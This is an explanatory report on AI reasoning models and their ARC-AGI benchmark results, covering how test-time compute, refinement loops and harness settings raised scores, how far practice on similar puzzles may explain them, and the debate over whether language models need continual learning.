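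Developers make these chains much better with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems with known solutions. Suppose a model writes 16 chains for one problem and 4 of them reach the right answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct chain is 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. The training program then makes the correct chains more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those differences, without anyone having to identify the good steps. Over many problems, habits such as checking a guess against the evidence become more common, because they appear more often in chains that succeed. But if all 16 chains fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

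A system can also make many attempts and choose among them. The model picks its words partly at random, so it produces a different chain each time. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of being right, six attempts would give a 26% chance of at least one right answer, and 100 attempts would give more than 99%. The system then has to pick out the right answer. It can take the most common one, have a second model score the chains, or test each proposed rule on the demonstrations. The reversing rule in the invented puzzle would pass that last test but give the wrong answer.

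In a **refinement loop**, the system revises a promising attempt instead of starting again. For example, it might report to the model that the rule "red moves right until it touches blue" fails on demonstration 3, and the model might change "right" to "towards blue". *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes such loops as the main theme of that year's competition. Jeremy Berman's system refined rules written in English, and another entrant's system refined Python programs and kept a library of useful pieces.

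Other competitors refined the network itself, adjusting its parameters on each puzzle's demonstrations before it answered. CompressARC, an extreme example, trains a network of only 76,000 parameters from scratch on each puzzle, with no other data. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles.

### What the models scored

ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 in December 2024 on 100 puzzles that were not public.

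| Attempts per puzzle | Total tokens | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% | about $27 |
| 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The costs are rough because ARC Prize estimated them from the price of a later model, o3-pro. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an earlier estimate for the 400 public puzzles of about $17 per puzzle with six attempts. Chollet estimated that paying a person would cost around $5 per puzzle.

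Both rows average about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra money bought more attempts rather than longer ones. Making about 170 times as many attempts roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Spending more raised the score, but each further gain cost much more. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a similar pattern, in which a model's scores typically level off as it reasons for longer.

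In March 2025 ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder puzzles. Many require several steps in sequence, or rules that change with context. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score under 30% even with a lot of compute. The o3 that OpenAI released in April scored 3.0%. OpenAI confirmed that this was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December, so the drop from 75.7% reflects a different model as well as harder puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two human testers solved each puzzle, but the average tester solved only 60% of them.

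The table shows how fast scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose after that, using results from the competition and from ARC Prize's leaderboard.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement loop | 54% | $31 |
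| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | not given |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | not given |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | not given |

The competition result is not comparable with the others because entrants had a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles. According to NVIDIA, the winners, two of its researchers, used a model with 4 billion parameters. Poetiq, the company behind the refinement loop in the table, built a **harness**, the software around a model that feeds it input, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. ARC Prize verified the harness's 54% score. Poetiq itself reports that the same harness did about as well with Claude Opus 4.5, at around $60 per puzzle.

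Vahdati and colleagues argue that every type of system scores two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and they take this as a sign of a fundamental limitation in combining concepts. But the best models in their own data dropped much less. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 93.0% to 68.8%, a factor of about 1.35, and Gemini 3 Deep Think went from 96% to 84.6%. In ARC Prize's later results, GPT-5.6 scores only five percentage points lower on the second test. If the limitation was fundamental in early 2025, developers overcame most of it within about a year, at least on puzzles of this kind.

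Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost of scoring around 90% on ARC-AGI-1 fell by a factor of 390 in a year, from about $4,500 a puzzle with o3 to $12 with GPT-5.2 Pro. They play down this drop because most of it came from making fewer attempts in parallel. But a model that needs far fewer attempts to reach a slightly higher score has surely become better at the puzzles.

### Whether test-time compute was an insight

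Chollet thought o3 showed that further progress depended on new ideas. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote. ARC Prize (2025) ranked reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models in importance.

The main ideas behind test-time compute were already public, though. In early 2022 Google researchers showed that large language models solved more maths problems when the prompt contained worked solutions, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Soon afterwards Eric Zelikman and colleagues published a method called STaR, in which a model writes solutions, trains on those that reached the right answer, and repeats. Game-playing programs had combined neural networks with search for years. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, taught itself chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself and looking ahead. Chollet pointed out that Hassabis had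 hinted in June 2023 that DeepMind was working on adding this kind of search to language models.

Competitors also caught up quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and published the method. By November 2026, eleven companies had models scoring above 50% on ARC-AGI-2, according to a count of ARC Prize's results.

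DeepSeek's account also casts doubt on part of Chollet's explanation of o3. He had speculated that o3 searched among chains of reasoning much as AlphaZero searches among moves, and he wrote that it relied on chains that human experts had written and labelled. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without such chains, and reported that AlphaZero-style search had not worked well. OpenAI may have done something different, but evidently a model of this type needs neither that kind of search nor expert-written chains.

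Fast copying is weak evidence that an idea was easy to find. DeepSeek's researchers knew from o1 that the approach could work, and not knowing that is a good part of what makes a discovery hard. The earlier publications are better evidence. Several well-funded laboratories had the same ingredients and an obvious reason to combine them, so one of them would probably have succeeded within a year or two even without OpenAI.

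An earlier start might not have helped much. A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on problems it always fails, and the models of 2020 would have solved far fewer problems to learn from. As with backpropagation, more resources made a known idea useful. The working combination behind test-time compute was new, but it required hardly any new principles.

Still, a forecast based on the trend in existing models would have been badly wrong. GPT models gained five percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 in four years. At that rate, reaching 85% would have taken another 64 years, but it took less than one. The jump was less abrupt than this comparison implies, because there were intermediate results. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports that o1 scored 32% at best, and that Berman had already reached 53% by combining Claude 3.5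 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, with an evolutionary search and a code interpreter. By the time o3 was announced, a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could score 81%, according to Chollet. So several groups were already getting closer to 85% by using more computation on each puzzle.

Chollet was right that larger pretrained models alone would not solve his puzzles, and that a solver would have to assemble a new procedure for each one. But nobody had to build the special programming language he proposed, because models that had learned from text could write the procedures in English or Python. They had picked up common sense in much the same way, while Lenat's team had tried to enter it by hand.

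In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues judged that engineering was now the main obstacle to higher accuracy on puzzles of this format, while solving them efficiently still needed new science. Commercial models went from 54% to 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 by July, as one would expect if the judgement about accuracy was right. Whether efficiency requires new science is still an open question. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets a target of 85% within strict computing limits. Nobody reached it in 2025, and the 2026 results are due on 4 December.

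### Practice on similar puzzles

Chollet's warning that developers can buy skill also applies to his own test. OpenAI said it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and at the time ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Vahdati and colleagues report that the winners of the 2025 competition used hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24%. Developers cannot train a model on the secret puzzles, but after training on enough similar ones, it may encounter few unfamiliar rules.

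Chollet and colleagues found a more surprising sign of practice in a commercial model, Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. The researchers concluded that the model had learned from a good deal of ARC data, but could not say whether Google had included the data on purpose or how much it raised the score.

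This objection has reasonable replies. Chollet published the training puzzles partly to help developers familiarise their systems with Core Knowledge, and knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle. Chollet and colleagues accept that reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know, and call this genuine progress. CompressARC's 20% also shows that a system can solve some puzzles without any practice, though puzzles that such a small network can solve may not demand much intelligence.

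Researchers could measure part of the effect by rewriting the hidden puzzles with unfamiliar symbols in a different layout. A large drop in scores would show that the models relied on knowing the format. If scores did not drop, the models might still have practised similar rules, so researchers would also need to write new kinds of puzzles. Scores for commercial models carry a further risk because ARC Prize measures them on "semi-private" puzzles that it has sent through companies' systems in earlier tests.

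Even if no test data leaked, high scores might show only skill at grid puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this concern about tests of this kind. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, although newer models closed that gap within months.

If practice explains much of the rise, the case for engineering gets stronger in one way, because companies can pay for more practice puzzles. But the scores are then weaker evidence of how well a model would learn something it hadn't been prepared for. Chollet and colleagues think developers can now reliably automate a type of task without new science if the model already knows enough about the field and a computer can check the results. Collecting the knowledge and building the checks still costs money, and they expect many tasks to remain too expensive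 for now. For other tasks, they think AI still needs new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge so that a model could reason well about a subject it had barely seen.

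## How the ARC-AGI-3 gap closed in 2026

In March 2026 ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 to test whether AI systems could learn tasks they had not practised. The two earlier tests used grid puzzles, but this one puts the system into an unfamiliar video game without giving it the rules or the goal. At launch no leading model scored above 0.5%, and in September one scored 99.9%. Much of that rise came from better models, but a good deal came from a change in the software around them. The low scores at launch, which had looked like evidence of a missing ability, were partly the result of an engineering fault.

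### The games and the human baseline

Each game is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. On each turn the player sees the grid and either presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reflexes don't help. In an invented example, clicking on a grey bar makes it longer. The player has to discover this by clicking, guess that the bar should reach a coloured square, and see whether that ends the level. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and aimed for levels that random play would beat at most once in 10,000 tries.

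To set a human baseline, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished every level on their first try. This is what ARC Prize means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, and it doesn't follow that a typical person can solve them all. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. (At launch it was the second-best player's number, which critics thought too strict.)

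A model's score on a level is the square of the ratio of baseline actions to the actions it took, with a small bonus for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, weighted 1 to 5, each with a baseline of 20 actions. A model that finishes the first level in 20 actions, the second in 40 and the third in 60, then gets stuck, has level scores of 100%, 25%, 11%, 0% and 0%. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.11) ÷ 15, or about 12%, although it completed three of the five levels.

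People lose points in the same way. Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%. But OpenAI estimated from gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The lower figure is easier to believe because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level.

### Scores on the same harness

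ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface, with no tools. A model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The table lists scores on that harness for games ARC Prize keeps off the web. The score for Claude Opus 5 comes from TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from Alberto.

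| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Squaring could make this rise look steeper than it was. A model that finished every level would score 7.8% if it took 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline, and 62.7% if it took 1.26 times as many. But ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do, so most of the rise probably came from models understanding more games.

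GPT-5.6 Sol was the first leading model to win a whole game under ARC Prize's supervision. ARC Prize noticed that the model usually figured out how a game worked but then failed to turn that knowledge into a plan. Alberto concluded in July that reaching 50% no longer required a more intelligent model and now depended on the scaffolding, or harness.

### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion that month after its staff looked through Sol's attempts. Sol reasons privately before each move and then sends a short reply. The harness kept the reply and deleted the reasoning. On move 10, for example, Sol might work out that it must park a red tile before a blue one can pass, and click the red tile. On move 11 it sees a parked red tile, and perhaps a brief note, but not the plan behind the click. It has to work out the game again, and may settle on a different plan.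 An observer who saw it think for a long time, learn little from experience and keep changing strategy could easily conclude that language models lack some basic ability to learn or plan.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most about 42 grids. People take about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game, so the harness could delete a model's first moves before the model finished the level.

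OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the system summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It also solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

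OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, and it tested Sol on the public games. ARC Prize won't publish official scores on those games because they are easier and developers can prepare for them. But preparation should have raised both of Sol's scores, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product Codex already used the same settings, so OpenAI didn't invent them for these games.

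Before launch, ARC Prize had seen a harness make an even larger difference. Researchers at Duke University built one that let a model run Python code to look up its own past moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but still scored 0% on another. ARC Prize took this as a reason to keep custom harnesses out of its official scores, because a harness that works on some games often fails on others. That is a fair reason, but the results also show that a model can score 0% for different reasons. Better access to its history was enough for the model to play the first game well, but it must have lacked something else in the second.

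Entrants in the 2026 competition, who have to publish their code, also found that elaborate harnesses could hurt performance. The AI lab Tufa Labs won first place at the end-of-June milestone with an entry in which a small open model writes and runs Python as it plays. The team reported that hand-crafted tools made the model perform worse. The third-placed entrant built a system to generate several candidate moves and choose among them, but his best run was with that system switched off.

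### GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on both kinds of harness. One of them, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, as OpenAI had done in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

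| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score on the Standard harness but hardly changed it with the Provider Adapter. This is most likely because the model spent much of its reasoning on the Standard harness recovering what it had already worked out. Oddly, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps with reasoning switched off it worked things out in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, while at low effort it worked them out in private and lost that work.

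The 99.9% run cost $18,817, less than any run on the Standard harness. OpenAI had achieved a higher score with o3 in 2024 by using far more computation, but this improvement came from somebody noticing that the harness was deleting useful text.

The harness explains only part of the rise. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 percentage points more than Sol had two months earlier, and letting it keep its reasoning added another 37 points. Sol had scored only 38.3% with the same two settings, on easier games. So Astra could do much that Sol could not, even though the Standard harness had understated Sol's abilities.

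Other companies soon reported similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in October, followed in November by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list has no column for the harness, so these scores can't extend the Standard series. Several smaller models remain far behind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

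### Whether the result is evidence of general intelligence

OpenAI claimed in its launch post that Astra had saturated the test, and TNW reported that the company declared the start of the AGI era based on the score. TNW objected to people comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the scores came from different harnesses, and admitted that it had made the same comparison. It argued that an assembled system had scored 99.9%, while OpenAI was selling a model.

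TNW is right that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, but its complaint about the assembled system is less convincing. Any developer can use the features in the Provider Adapter, and people playing these games also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A harness that deletes a model's reasoning gives the model a handicap that no human tester had. ARC Prize, however, believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness too. A person with a failing memory can still do well by keeping good notes, and Astra could have done the same.

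Astra did keep unusually good notes. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves should come next. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stood for the colours of two mechanisms. The shorthand, which Astra developed while playing, was something like the special language that Chollet had thought a solver would need. In a separate test with a code interpreter, Astra wrote programs to navigate a maze and predict the movements of guards, and another to check those predictions against what happened. The checks are better evidence of understanding than the notation, because a wrong model of the game would have failed them.

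With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need many more actions than a person. It called the result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do.

ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". This is consistent with its statement at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A model also only has to remember what happens within one game, so the test doesn't show whether it can keep what it learns for later tasks. ARC Prize now wants to test for open-ended innovation and for AI that improves itself. In April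 its researchers had described machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation as "still well outside our reach". Astra's score is not evidence for or against that claim, because none of the games requires that kind of innovation.

### What changed in training

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Astra did so much better than Sol on the same harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and large bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say what was new. The scores could be the result of more compute and more practice with known methods, or of a new idea that OpenAI has kept to itself.

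There is a serious possibility that OpenAI trained its model on similar games, as there was with similar puzzles for the first two tests. The ARC Prize Foundation points out that a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The same method should work for games. ARC Prize made the hidden games deliberately unlike the public ones, so copies of the public games would help less, but a developer could commission thousands of new games built on the same basic ideas about objects, space and movement. If OpenAI did this, it closed the gap with money and known methods, and the score is weaker evidence for the same reason as in the earlier tests.

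According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index at launch, the same score as the model it replaced, with large gains on some tests and losses on others. This is only weak evidence against a leap in general ability, because a model could get much better at learning unknown rules without improving on tests of knowledge and office work, and because the firm replaced that version of the index with a harder one the next day.

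A developer could measure how much practice matters by training two copies of a model, one with invented games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3 and one without, and having ARC Prize test both on the same harness. If the copy without the games scored almost as well, practice would not explain the rise in scores, and the developer could remove other changes one at a time to find the one that did.

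## Continual learning as the disputed missing piece

A model can work out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game while it plays, but playing doesn't change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The next time it plays, it has to work out the rules again unless the software around it has kept notes. People in most jobs are valuable largely because they build on what they have already learned. Many researchers who expect AGI to take longer therefore cite the lack of continual learning as a reason. It is hard to say whether fixing this requires a new insight, because developers already have several partial substitutes and keep improving them.

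### What it would require

In a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Asawa defined continual learning as learning that is sample-efficient, happens during use and remains stable over a long time. For example, someone newly hired to edit a show's videos needs to hear only once or twice that the host dislikes long introductions. She learns this while working, and six months later she still remembers it and still knows how to edit. If the host changes his mind, she drops the old rule.

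A neural network trained on something new can suddenly lose what it knew before, a problem researchers first noticed over 35 years ago and call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because many skills share the same weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports some evidence that larger language models forget more.

A made-up network with two weights shows how learning a new task can break an old one. The network multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 1. The old task is to output 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1, which the network already does. The new task is to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. The network outputs 1, so training raises the first weight to 3. The second weight stays at 1 because its input was 0 and it therefore didn't contribute to the error. The network now gets the new task right, but on the old task it outputs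 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

Weights of 3 and −1 would get both tasks right, and training on both examples together would find them. Developers do something similar when they mix old data with new. But this requires the old data and a lot of computation, so it is impractical every time one user corrects a model.

### The partial substitutes

The simplest substitute is to leave the weights unchanged and put the experience in the context, the text that a model can use while answering. Models learn from context with far fewer examples than they need in training, but this takes much more memory. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Llama 3 70B stores 35 million times as much information per token of context (320 kilobytes) as per token of training text (about 0.075 bits).

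Suppose a job generates 20,000 tokens of text an hour. Six months of full-time work, about 1,040 hours, would produce 21 million tokens, which would take up 6.7 terabytes of memory at Llama's rate. If the job involves watching a screen, at about a million tokens per hour of video, the total is about a billion tokens and 330 terabytes. Newer designs need less memory, but context lengths are still well short of these token counts. In January 2026 Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*State of AI in 2026*) that he expected contexts to grow from one million tokens to two or five million that year, and that 100 million would be a true breakthrough. The text job would need 4 to 10 times the context he expected, and the screen job 200 to 500 times.

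A system can also write notes to read later, or search a store of documents for relevant passages, which is called retrieval. Both methods save space by leaving information out. Dwarkesh Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because its summary of the session didn't record why the change had been made.

Companies also retrain their models often. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher on the same Lex Fridman Podcast episode, regards the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and 5.2 as a slow kind of continual learning, since OpenAI could correct faults that users had found. He thinks updating a whole model for each person would cost too much. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* accepts that a company could build very powerful coding agents by training each month's model on successful sessions, but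 denies that this is the same ability as continual learning. Monthly retraining won't help a model apply a user's correction the next day.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the cost of customising a model. The developer freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, whose product is added to one of the model's large weight matrices. For a weight matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, two matrices of width 16 contain about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million. Raschka cites research showing that LoRA "learns less but forgets less", so it is better suited to teaching a model preferences and making small adjustments than to teaching it a new profession.

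### Patel's argument

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that the lack of continual learning would hold AI back for years. He had spent over 100 hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help him write. He rated the models five out of ten and found that, unlike his human editors, they didn't improve with practice. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions improved after he had rewritten about four paragraphs, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended.

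Patel compared the use of notes to teaching the saxophone through a line of beginners, each of whom plays once and then leaves. The next beginner reads instructions based on everyone's mistakes, but however good the instructions get, no beginner will play well on the first try. He estimated that if AI progress stopped, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, but said he saw no obvious way to add such learning to current models.

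In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that AI companies were paying for thousands of practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this "pre-baking" is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

One of Patel's examples comes from a dinner with a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argued that nobody will build a training programme for how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. A person picks up hundreds of such skills without anyone planning it.

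### Sutskever, Karpathy and Hassabis

Ilya Sutskever sees a broader problem. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this "a very fundamental thing". A model that could update its weights safely but generalised badly would still need thousands of corrections where a person needs one or two. Solving forgetting would therefore not be enough for him, which is one reason he says the field has returned to an age of research.

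Andrej Karpathy thinks the remaining problems are "tractable, but they're still difficult". He expects a major change in the algorithms behind language models and guessed that continual learning was "three or four or five" big papers away, according to Transformer. He misjudged how soon coding agents would become useful, but they improved without continual learning, so that mistake is little reason to doubt this estimate. Demis Hassabis also regards continual learning as unsolved, and has estimated that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs.

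All three expect new ideas, but none treats those ideas as out of reach for a well-funded laboratory. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, compared continual learning to reasoning before OpenAI's o1 model, as a limitation that holds "until one day someone discovers a magic trick". His description is close to a constant hazard rate, where the chance of a discovery in the next year stays the same however long the problem has gone unsolved.

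### Whether the companies' spending supports Patel

Patel assumes that a company would not pay to train a skill into a model if it expected the model to soon learn that skill by itself. But the training may pay for itself before then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an environment for teaching Excel costs $1 million and earns an extra $200,000 a month. It pays for itself in five months, and if a humanlike learner arrives after two years, the company has still made a profit of $3.8 million. With these numbers, the company should refuse to buy the environment only if it expects the learner within five months.

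The spending is therefore weak evidence about what companies expect over the next several years. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of buying such environments if it expects a humanlike learner within three years, and a 99% chance if it doesn't. Someone who was 50% confident that the company expects such a learner should lower that confidence only to 48% after seeing the purchase.

Patel anticipates the related reply that it is cheaper to train a common skill once than to have every copy learn it. He agrees for skills like using a browser, but says that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. This is a good argument that continual learning would be valuable, but it isn't evidence of when the companies expect to have it. He also asks why a company about to automate AI research would bother teaching its models to use PowerPoint. One plausible answer is that the skill brings in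 revenue, which pays for the research.

In a later essay, he himself gives another reason to train skills in advance. He says practice environments have produced an AI "at least competent enough to start getting some real-world experience". Nobody would give real work to a model that couldn't use a browser, so training some skills in advance is useful even if models can soon learn on the job.

Commitments that pay off only over many years, such as ten-year contracts for environments that teach narrow office skills, would be better evidence. Public statements by company staff suggest the opposite. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called continual learning "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Both have an interest in optimism. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*,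 from August 2026, Patel still described it as yet to come.

Patel's inference does show that today's models can't learn on the job as an employee might. If they could learn Excel by using it for a week, companies would have far less reason to buy the environments.

### Lambert's case for better context

In his reply, *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Lambert argues that Patel wants machines to learn the way people do, when they only need to get the same results. He compares this to flight, where engineers stopped copying birds and improved the aeroplane. He had argued earlier that language models reason, though not as humans do, and he expects systems built on them to learn continually, also in their own way. He calls the problem an "algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that distracts clever people, and thinks scaling current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human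 learning.

In practice, he means giving models much more information. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he suggested that a writer supply all their blog posts and a description of their style, which few users do. A capable model with all of that in its context would appear to learn fast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same case in detail in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He would give Patel's writing assistant a collection of Patel's past corrections at the start of each session, and would have Claude Code record the reason for an improvement in a code comment. He also points out that human employees need a lot of training, and that almost nobody has invested as much in teaching an AI system one job.

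These suggestions would probably fix much of what annoyed Patel. Keeping GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning raised its ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 percentage points without changing its weights, which also supports Lambert's view. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and written memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, though its author calls part of the proposal an untested sketch.

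The case is weaker for skills that are hard to put into words. Mowshowitz responds to the saxophone example that, with enough work, he could write a program for a robot to play it. He may be right, but that would be a separate engineering project for one skill, which is what Patel complains about. Long contexts also work less well than their advertised length suggests. Amodei told Patel that performance may degrade when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

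Lambert conceded to Fridman that a language model doesn't learn from feedback as an employee does, and that this limits its ability to replace any remote worker. But he claims that AI can keep progressing without replacing workers one for one. A firm could reorganise its work around a system that is excellent at some things and forgets others. That could have a large economic effect, even if the system never met a strict definition of AGI.

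### Kokotajlo's argument from the whole fleet

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, takes the limitation more seriously than Lambert does. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he says he is very unimpressed by most talk of limits, because deep learning has overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. But he finds two limits plausible, continual learning and data efficiency, and would not be surprised if the field had made only a small part of the progress needed to reach human level on either.

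Kokotajlo doubts that AI needs to close those gaps before it can speed up AI research. A model might learn slowly from each example, but a company could collect examples from every agent it has deployed. In place of continual learning, the agents could manage huge file systems, and the company could update the weights regularly and quickly build new practice environments. He expects the missing abilities to follow soon after research speeds up. In a reply to Patel's June essay, he described companies adding a round of training every week and later every day, and replacing a clumsy method with a more elegant one.

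A fleet can compensate better when its agents' jobs have more in common. Suppose 10,000 agents each handle five tasks a day. If the tasks are similar, such as filling in a standard tax form, the company gets 50,000 relevant examples a day. If each agent works for a different laboratory with its own way of preparing slides, the company gets only five relevant examples a day for each laboratory.

An AI company's own research is close to the best case for Kokotajlo's argument, since thousands of agents share one codebase, one set of tools and one body of past experiments. Such a company can also run a customised model more cheaply than an individual can. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 runs efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 responses at once, and that running a private set of weights for one person might be at least 100 times less efficient. An AI company could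 easily keep a private model that busy. So fleet learning might work well enough to speed up AI research while Patel's podcast tools stay at five out of ten.

Patel finds the plan "super implausible" because the automated researcher would have to discover how to learn from experience without a child's basic learning abilities. His scepticism is reasonable, but inventors don't need to have the abilities they build into machines, as when people who were slow at arithmetic designed the calculator.

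### Methods that change the weights

Patel is more hopeful about the technical problem in his 2026 essay, where he no longer considers network design the main obstacle and names several ideas that he thinks ought to work. One is on-policy self-distillation, which uses two copies of a model. The "teacher" has a week's work in its context, and the "student" has none of it. The student attempts a task, and at each token the training program compares the two copies' probabilities for the next word. If the teacher's context shows that a firm files invoices by supplier, the teacher might give "supplier" a 90% chance where the student gives it 20%. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so some of the information in the teacher's context enters the student's weights.

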